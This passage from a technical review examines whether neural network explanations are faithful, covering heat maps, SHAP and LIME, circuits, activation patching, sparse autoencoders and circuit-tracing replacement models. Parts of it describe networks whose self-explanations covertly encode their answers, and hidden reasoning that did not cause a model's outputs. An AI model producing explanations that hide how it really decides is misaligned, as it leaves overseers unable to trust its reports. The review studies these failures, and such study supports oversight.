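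Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM's expected score in the invisible region is positive wherever the image isn't black, for a simple network with random initial weights and more than 20 filters. The result adds little to the experiment, because the weighted sum of the maps in such a network is as likely to be negative as positive. The expected score is positive only because the ReLU discards the negative values.

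The error comes from Grad-CAM's formula, so it could affect any network whose later layers treat positions differently. Many newer classifiers, including ResNets, average each final feature map over all positions before a single linear layer. The gradient is then the same at every position, so averaging it loses no information and Grad-CAM agrees with HiResCAM. Users can check this condition from the architecture. Meeting it rules out only this error, and HiResCAM's score of zero doesn't show that its map of the visible region is faithful.

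### Networks that are sums of known parts

Knowing that some pixels don't matter leaves open how much the others do. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, made the complete answer available by training networks that are sums of smaller networks, such as

F(x) = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₃)

Each smaller network receives only a few of the features, so its output is the exact contribution of those features. When a smaller network receives two features, as f₁ does, the researchers compare its output with the sum of the explanation's scores for both. They measure the error by the cosine distance between the list of exact contributions and the explanation's list, which is 0 if the lists are proportional and 1 if they are perpendicular.

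SHAP's error was 0.001 on each of three tabular data sets, about house prices, reoffending and credit, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.193. On a reduced version of MNIST, SHAP's error was 0.049 and LIME's was 0.253.

SHAP's success follows from its definition. By linearity and completeness, the marginal Shapley values of a term's features add up to the term's output minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Exact Shapley values would therefore have no error on this test, so any remaining error must come from estimating them.

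LIME's errors are harder to interpret. The researchers convert its coefficients into contributions by multiplying each by the feature's value. For f(x) = x₁² + x₂ at the input (1, 1), each term contributes 1, but the slopes in a narrow neighbourhood are 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the feature values, which are both 1, gives scores of 2 and 1, at a cosine distance of 0.05 from the true contributions, even though the slopes describe f correctly near the input. The study shows that LIME often estimates each term's contribution poorly, but not that it gets the local slopes wrong.

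Carmichael and Scheirer also tested five methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, and all five did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. They argue that a method that underperforms on simple sums shouldn't be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more interactions. This is a reasonable warning about LIME. But SHAP's success on simple sums doesn't imply that it will do well on ordinary networks, because that success depends on the lack of interactions between the terms. Even for such sums, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that the scores don't show whether raising a feature would raise the output.

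### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

People often want to know whether a network relies on a spurious signal, meaning a feature it shouldn't use, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated whether explanations reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't already suspect.

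They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the youngest age group, then trained networks with the usual loss to estimate bone age. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the signal instead of the tag, and they repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three signals.

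They then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Besides three familiar methods, they tested guided backpropagation, which computes a modified gradient with negative values set to zero at each step back through the network.

| Method | Bone age: relies on tag | Bone age: normal | Knee: relies on tag | Knee: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
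|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. For dogs, the gradient maps of normal networks are even slightly closer to the ideal map than those of networks that rely on the tag.

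The comparison has two weaknesses. A network counts as normal if adding the tag rarely changes its classification, but the tag may still change its scores, and a map that shows this effect is faithful. The ideal map is also correct only if a network that relies on the tag uses nothing else, which the 85% threshold doesn't establish.

A user who suspects nothing will probably look at images without the tag. For these images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of networks that rely on the tag with those of normal networks. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the first three methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that users wouldn't notice the problem from the maps, although by their own rule of thumb values below 0.4 mean only weak similarity. Their conclusion is still plausible, because Choi and Farnia found large differences even between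 the maps of networks trained on separate parts of one data set, so a difference alone wouldn't suggest a hidden tag. But the maps may still be faithful, since a faithful explanation of a prediction for an untagged image needn't involve the tag. The user would be wrong to assume that it also describes what the network does with tagged images.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the similarity measure. In a toy example, the comparison on untagged images gave 0.991 for an ideal explanation method and 0.996 for one that returned pure noise. They propose training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network being explained relies on the signal. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, fitted the classifier to explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the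 rest.

The classifier was right at least 98% of the time with integrated gradients and pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, even for images that had no signal and belonged to unrelated classes. People see nothing suspicious in the heat maps for those images. With two-dimensional shapes, the accuracy on such images was only 59–69%. So heat maps can contain information about a shortcut even when its signal isn't in the image. But the classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers for that signal, so it doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know what to look for.

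Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating of a flawed network was 4 without an explanation. It was 3 with SmoothGrad, with a list of influential training examples, or with TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious signals, the median fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with the other two.

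They conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning. That is right if an effective method must lead people to reject a flawed network, but the explanations weren't useless. Among people who got no warning, those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave a normal network a median rating of 4 and a flawed one a 3, while those shown no explanations gave both a median of 4.

### Words outside the selection

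*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) uses about 100,000 real beer reviews. In its network, a generator reads the whole review and selects some of the words, and an encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. Training rewarded accurate ratings and short, connected selections. It would seem that a word outside the selection can't influence the rating, so any explanation that ranks it first must be wrong.

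However, the generator can pass on information through its choice of words. Suppose it selects only "very" whenever a review contains "very good", and the encoder gives "very" the top rating. Then "good" affects the rating although it isn't selected. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. To exclude handshakes, they gave the network only the selected words and kept the review only if the generator selected all of them again. For the reviews they kept, deleting all the other words leaves the rating unchanged.

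This check removed 15.9% of the reviews for the network that rated appearance, 39.2% for the one that rated palate and 72.0% for the one that rated aroma. Some of these reviews probably didn't need to be removed, since the generator may only have dropped a "the" the second time. The researchers also removed reviews in which no single selected word changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 12% and 23% of the reviews remained.

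On these, LIME ranked a word outside the selection first in 3–15% of cases, depending on the aspect. SHAP did so in 3–5% and L2X, a method that learns to pick the most informative words, in 7–13%. SHAP ranked at least one outside word above a clearly relevant one in 9–17% of reviews, LIME in 14–32% and L2X in 29–32%. In one review, the only clearly relevant word for palate was "gorgeous". L2X left it out of its top 13 words and put "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first, an answer that people judging by plausibility would probably have preferred.

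Not all of these errors show that an explanation is unfaithful. As Camburu and colleagues acknowledge, LIME and SHAP describe average effects over many variants of a text, whereas the selection shows which words the network used in one particular text. Their example is a model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the output is 0.9, and "nice" does not affect it. But the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", because "nice" would affect the output if "very" or "good" were missing. If a network followed this rule and selected "very good", the test would count ranking "nice" above "very" as an error, even if SHAP had calculated the Shapley values exactly.

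L2X's errors are harder to excuse because it is meant to find the words the network used. However, the user must specify the number of words in advance, and the researchers chose numbers between 13 and 23 based on the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted.

### Graph networks that report their own reasons

A handshake turns the selection itself into a misleading explanation. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, study the same danger in graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Their networks explain themselves. An extractor e selects a part R of the graph G, and a classifier g uses only R to make the prediction:

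f(G) = g(e(G))

R serves as the network's explanation. Because R is a step in the computation and the training loss usually has a term that favours short explanations, this isn't a post-hoc method.

In one data set, each graph contains some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so they reveal nothing about the answer. But a network can solve the task perfectly with this rule:

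- If there are at least as many red nodes as blue, the extractor selects the green node. Otherwise it selects the violet one.
- The classifier answers "no" when it receives the green node and "yes" when it receives the violet one.

The extractor has already counted the red and blue nodes and uses green and violet to encode the result. A user who sees the explanation will think that the violet node led to the answer "yes". Swapping green and violet in both parts of the rule gives another perfect network, with the explanations for the two answers reversed.

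Azzolin and colleagues prove that this is an optimal solution for five existing architectures. They assume that there is one such uninformative node for each class in every graph, that the correct label depends only on the graph, and that the extractor gives every node either the highest score or a fixed low one and always selects at least one node. For SMGNN, one of the five architectures, the loss is the classification loss plus

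(λ/|V|) Σ_u p_u

and a term that pushes each score p_u towards 0 or 1. Here |V| is the number of nodes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a graph has five red nodes, three blue ones, a green one and a violet one, selecting only the green node costs λ/10, the lowest possible penalty. Selecting all the red and blue nodes costs 8λ/10. Both choices allow perfect classification, so the loss favours the misleading explanation. A second theorem extends this to larger uninformative parts, which need not appear in every graph. As long as they are no larger than the true explanation, selecting them never gives a higher loss.

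The theorems show that networks with misleading explanations are among the best solutions, but training might find others. The experiments therefore tested three architectures trained with their original losses. The data were the coloured graphs, handwritten digits divided into patches (MNISTsp), molecules (MUTAG), and sentences with a sentiment label, each with a comma and a full stop added (SST2P).

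They checked the explanations with their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

where d measures the difference between two predictions. If R really is sufficient for the prediction, deleting other parts of the graph shouldn't change it. Trying all the possible deletions would take too long, so the researchers try a limited number, 50 in their main comparison of such tests, and reject the explanation if any of them changes the predicted class.

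The graph with five red and three blue nodes shows why the choice of deletions matters. The prediction is "no" and the explanation is the green node. A common test deletes everything except the explanation, which leaves no red or blue nodes. The extractor therefore selects green again, the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes. Another test deletes only edges, so the number of nodes can't change. EST may also delete three of the red nodes, which leaves a blue majority and changes the answer to "yes".

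| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% |
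| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% |

DIR learned the digits and molecules too poorly for its explanations to be worth checking. Of the ten accurate combinations of architecture and data set, seven had rejection ratios of about half or more. On the coloured graphs, DIR and SMGNN selected green and violet nodes. In the sentences, DIR selected punctuation and words such as "the". On the digits, GSAT selected the digit itself, while SMGNN selected background patches. But SMGNN consistently selected emotional words in the sentences, so the same architecture can fail on one data set and do well on another.

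The rejection ratio can overstate or understate the share of misleading explanations. Deletions can produce unrealistic graphs, on which the prediction may change even if the explanation was good, and this may have inflated the figures for molecules. EST also misses some misleading explanations. When it was tested on coloured graphs with networks known to give only misleading explanations, it rejected about half of them with 50 deletions per graph. An explanation that includes too much passes easily, and GSAT's rejection ratio on the sentences was 0.0% because it selected every word.

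The researchers chose settings that favour short explanations, so the seven failures also aren't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. For DIR, they reduced the share of the graph an explanation may contain from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs and from 60% to 10% on the sentences.

Nobody intended these networks to mislead, so they are direct evidence that gradient descent can produce misleading explanations by accident. They don't quite fit the definition of accidental failure used for post-hoc explanations, because their training targeted the explanations by favoring short ones. Training an ordinary classifier creates no such incentive to hide information in a code.

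In ordinary networks too, an explanation can be accurate about the last part of the network but misleading about the whole. The classifier g does decide by the colour it receives, and any faithful explanation of g alone would give colour as the reason. Analysing only the later layers of an ordinary network carries the same risk if the earlier layers have already done most of the computation that determines the prediction. A post-hoc method applied to the whole function f can avoid this mistake, since deleting red or blue nodes changes f's prediction.

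### Whether these results apply to ordinary networks

Many of these set-ups are artificial. Few networks are built so that they cannot use a quarter of the image, and few data sets have a tag on every image of one class and on no others. This can bias the results in either direction. A tag that perfectly predicts the class is probably easier to detect than a subtle, unreliable shortcut. Camburu and colleagues also warn that networks may solve synthetic tasks with unusually simple functions, which would make them easier to explain than networks trained on real tasks. In the graph experiments, however, the pressure for very short explanations makes failure more likely.

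A single counterexample refutes a guarantee, however unusual the task, as long as the guarantee covers the network. The experiment on the invisible strip refutes the claim that Grad-CAM highlights only regions that can influence a convolutional network trained by gradient descent, but it doesn't refute that claim for networks that average their final feature maps. The graph experiments refute the claim that an accurate self-explaining network must reveal the nodes it relies on, but they don't directly test any post-hoc method.

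Estimating how common such failures are would require a representative sample of the networks people use and their correct explanations. The researchers know the correct explanations only because they changed the data, chose a special architecture or discarded inputs they couldn't be sure about. Camburu and colleagues came closest to ordinary conditions, with real reviews and an existing architecture, but they could test the explanations on less than a quarter of the reviews, and those may not be typical of the rest.

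## Experiments on explanations of a network's internal parts

Explanations of units, directions and circuits can fail to show how a network works, even though they use its weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. In practice, two conflicting internal explanations can both pass the usual tests, and some methods find explanations for networks with random weights that are as convincing as those for trained networks.

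### Feature visualizations and natural images

If a feature visualization of a "cat" unit shows what the unit detects in cats, the network should process the visualization much as it processes photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues, who also proved theorems about what a unit's maximum and minimum can reveal, tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1, a standard image classifier. They visualized the last-layer units because each stands for one known class.

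For each layer, they compared the activations for pairs of images by their Spearman correlation, which measures whether the same units are among the most and least active for both. Let s_same be the average correlation for two photographs of the same class, s_diff the average for photographs of different classes, and s_vis the average for a photograph and the visualization of its class. The normalised similarity is

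(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The similarity is 1 if a cat photograph resembles the cat visualization as much as it resembles other cat photographs, and 0 if it resembles the visualization no more than it resembles a photograph of a pizza. It was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

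Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualizations may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colours and edges. But they expected the middle layers, which earlier research had described as responding to parts of objects, to process both similarly. They conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The correlation covers all the units in a layer, many of which may have nothing to do with recognising cats. A visualization could activate the units that matter for cats and also, because of its unnatural textures, hundreds of others. The reader's main conclusion can also be right despite a low similarity, since the cat unit does respond to cats. The measurement does show that a visualization can strongly activate a unit by a largely different route from the one photographs take,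 so the patterns in it may play no part in the network's response to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that high similarity wouldn't prove that a visualization is reliable either. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. The test is also hard to apply to hidden units, where visualizations would be most useful, because nobody knows in advance which photographs to compare the visualizations with.

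### Many circuits in one network

A common test of a circuit is whether it still produces the behaviour after the researcher removes the rest of the network. More than one circuit can pass this test. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and that a network has to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

b₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

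The output is y = a₁ − 2a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and the network answers "true" if y is above 0.5. y is 2 when the correct answer is "true" and 0 otherwise.

With only a₁ and a₂, y is 1 or 0 and every answer is still correct. This circuit detects that at least one input is 1, then excludes the case where both are. With only b₁ and b₂, every answer is also correct, but this circuit detects x₁ without x₂ or x₂ without x₁. Each circuit is sufficient on its own, but neither is the only way the network computes XOR.

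*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this situation overdetermination and regards it as the main difficulty for methods that intervene on a network's parts. In practice, someone who wants to remove a behaviour might find and delete the circuit a₁, a₂, then see that the network behaves exactly as before. Language models can also compensate when researchers delete one of their parts.

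Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a very small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tried every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own.

For each of these circuits, the researchers looked for logic gates that its units could represent. The unit a₁ in the example above takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if we count every value above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2. The other units in a circuit rule out some of these interpretations, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

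Many of these explanations are probably very similar, since adding a superfluous unit to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. The number therefore overstates how many substantially different explanations there are. But Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. A formal proof that a circuit is sufficient wouldn't single one out either, because several circuits could each have such a proof.

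The median number of explanations grew from 38 in networks with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, even though the researchers skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because less of the network was redundant for each gate.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in its first layers, which had up to 128 units each, but the small layers at the end contained 3,209 valid circuits. All these networks are tiny compared with language models, and the researchers concede that the problem might not affect those. But they think anyone who believes this has to show why the problem would disappear in larger networks.

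Whether it matters that 85 circuits fit depends on the claim. If a reader only wants to know that certain parts are sufficient, all 85 are correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, which is sensible but hard to do when the network is too large to list them all.

### Patching activations

Activation patching is a less drastic test than deleting the rest of the network. Researchers run the model on one input, store a component's activation, and substitute it for the same component's activation on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching a component from the first prompt into the second changes the answer to "Paris", the component probably matters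 for recalling where a landmark is.

Many researchers believe that language models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so they also patch single directions. If h_A and h_B are a component's activations on the two inputs and v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output exactly as expected even if the network doesn't normally use v to carry the information. Their example has one input x, three hidden units and the output y:

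h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The unit h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so the signal seems to travel through h₃. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works only because it uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is never active otherwise, but the result makes it look as though v carried the input.

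Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that nobody had trained to be misleading. In the task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. According to earlier research, some parts of the model detect whether the repeated name, John, came first or second in the sentence, and later parts use this position to avoid that name. If a patch replaces this position with the one from a sentence where the first two names are swapped, the model should become more likely to answer "John".

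The researchers used gradient descent to search for a direction with this effect in the hidden activations of the model's eighth MLP layer (a small fully connected network inside the model). Earlier research had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The researchers then measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

| Patch | Reduction in the gap |
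|---|---|
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |

If a direction really carries the information, removing the part of it that can't affect the output should make little difference, but here it removed most of the effect. Patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, slightly increased the gap. The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, that reduced the gap by 140.7%. It still reduced the gap by 127.5% after a similar removal, so the test doesn't reject every direction.

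Illusory directions are easy to find in an MLP layer because many directions in its hidden activations have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations don't affect any later computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

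The small network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Its output is the sum of x along v, −x along the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2, and x along h₃, so one could equally say that v carries the signal and the other two contributions cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network. They consider such cancellation implausible in a real language model, because their results suggest that every MLP layer between two communicating components would need to contain a cancelling pair.

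Their argument is fairly convincing for GPT-2 Small, where the patch's effect disagrees with both the effect of patching the whole layer and the earlier circuit analysis. But the answer also depends on what people want from the explanation. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that the directions remain useful for predicting and manipulating the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's answers, but someone who wants to know how the model processed the original sentence needs evidence about activations that occur normally, and no input to the small network makes h₂ equal 2.

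### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if patching the network's activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In the small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to match their variables to groups of units, including at least one for each algorithm.

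In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activations h. They patch some coordinates of φ(h), then apply the inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations. Usually φ is a linear map that only rotates or reflects the space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if φ can be any invertible function.

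They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, under some fairly weak assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

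Roughly, the activations in a layer identify the input, so φ can compute the algorithm's answer from them and select an activation that produces it. The match then depends on the complexity of φ and is almost no evidence of how the network solves the task.

The proof guarantees only that such a φ exists, and finding it from limited data could be impossible. So Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps for Pythia, a family of language models, on a version of the task with the two names, and tested the maps on new examples. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, even before training. The researchers also got perfect matches for randomly initialised models of every size they tried, including sizes that never learned the task.

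Linear maps approached a perfect match only late in training, in a trend similar to the model's task accuracy. A high score with a linear map is much better evidence because a random network doesn't get one. But there is evidence that networks don't store all information linearly, so a researcher who uses only linear maps may miss some variables.

In a simpler task, the algorithm's variables seemed hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but could be found in every layer with non-linear maps. The scores don't show whether the variables were already in the third layer or the non-linear maps created them. For one algorithm in this task, though, every kind of map failed, with scores around 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still being too simple.

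### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations x as a combination of a few items from a long list. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies one to a model trained on brain recordings, uses this version:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

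The vector z has more entries than x, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry of z, called a latent, and give the latent a name such as "legal language". In automated scoring, a language model describes the latent instead, then uses that description to predict which texts will activate it.

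Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, apply sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The latents still look interpretable, and the automated interpretability scores don't distinguish these models from trained ones.

One likely reason is that the text itself has a lot of structure, which a random network preserves. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. A latent can then respond to a particular word simply because the word was in the text.

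The description of such a latent may still be faithful, since those texts do activate it. But it doesn't show that the network has learned a concept or uses it to produce its answers. The latents of a trained model may well be more meaningful than those of a random one, but a high automated score isn't evidence of this if random networks score just as well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. Some regions appeared significant by chance because the researchers had tested so many without correcting for the number of tests.

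The paper runs a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, after randomizing its weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive, but these correlations would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment to some extent. This is harder to correct for, because the words carry the sentiment and the random network preserves enough of that information for the classifier to use.

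The paper therefore calls for researchers to apply the same method to null models, which are versions of the network that lack the supposed mechanism, and compare the results. Suppose a trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference to the score, the chance of this would be 1/21, or about 4.8%. Researchers can also randomise a single block or shuffle the labels, depending on what they want to rule out, and many of these comparisons need no additional training.

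The paper acknowledges that such a test is easy to pass. In the XOR example, both circuits would easily beat a random network, but neither fully explains how the network works. The paper also cites findings from 2026 about models that reason in hidden activations instead of words. Researchers had proposed explanations of how this hidden reasoning shapes the models' answers, but the reasoning often turned out not to cause the answers at all.

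### Replacement models for language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for explaining large language models. The researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features trained to imitate those layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then trace how the features influence one another and the answer to a particular prompt, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

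The graph describes the replacement model, so how well it explains the original depends on how closely the two models match. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was harder than average because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error of the MLP outputs was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, it was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

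To get closer to the original, the researchers build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. It adds whatever the features did not reproduce as a constant. For example, if an MLP output is 5 and the features add up to 4, the constant is 1. The local model also keeps the original's attention patterns on that prompt, which determine how information moves between tokens, so all its outputs match the original's.

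This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose a change to the prompt's activations raises the true MLP output from 5 to 7 but raises the sum of the features only from 4 to 4.5. The constant stays at 1, so the local model gives 5.5 instead of 7.

The constants can also make up a large part of the explanation. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from the unexplained constants. With separate features for each layer, only 37% came from the prompt.

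Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared how the two models respond to changes. When they changed the activations at one layer, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences accumulated over several layers, so the directions of the effects gradually became less accurate and their sizes could become completely wrong.

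More features made the replacement model's answers match the original model's more often. But they also made the sizes of these effects less accurate, and seemed to make their directions slightly less accurate too. So agreement between the two models' answers is a poor measure of whether they use the same mechanism.

The graphs still contain real information about the original model. For pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence predicted by the graph with the effect they measured on the later feature when they removed the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a strong arrow in the graph is a good reason to suspect a real connection. They treat the graphs as hypotheses and check the steps they consider most important with experiments on the original model.

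Some errors are hard to notice in the graph itself. When the model had to complete an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph with separate features for each layer showed a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph combined them into features at the first layer, which made it much easier to read. But Copenhagen and Denmark features also seemed to reinforce each other across several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful than the per-layer one.

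The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some words and not others. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph shows the word "National" having hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed, so the model probably did not ignore the word.

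## What tests and audits by sampling can establish

Most people who use explanations can't prove anything about their network, but they can run it on a few hundred inputs and check whether the explanation holds. Researchers have designed several such tests, which expose some bad explanations. Random sampling can also give a statistical guarantee, though usually for a narrower claim than readers of a heat map have in mind.

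### Randomising the weights or the labels

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) bases two tests on this idea. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new heat map with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled image labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

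Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. If two networks work differently but get the same map, the map can't correctly describe how they differ. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails the tests is useless for tasks such as debugging, which is hard to dispute for the networks they tested.

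The results for integrated gradients are harder to interpret. A bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of the network were randomised, but the signs of the scores were soon unrelated to the original ones. A similar pattern occurs for a linear function f(x) = w · x with a black baseline, where the score of pixel i is w_i x_i. New weights change the signs, but black pixels still score zero and bright pixels still tend to have large scores. These scores are exact for both sets of weights, so the resemblance isn't an error, but a recognisable bird in the map is no evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

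*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. If an image contains only one object, very different networks may all respond to that object. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

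A map can pass the original weight test and still be unfaithful, because it can change completely with the weights and be wrong both times. Grad-CAM passes the test, but in the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained, it highlighted pixels that had no path to the output. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the resulting change in the maps as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

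### Deleting the highlighted pixels

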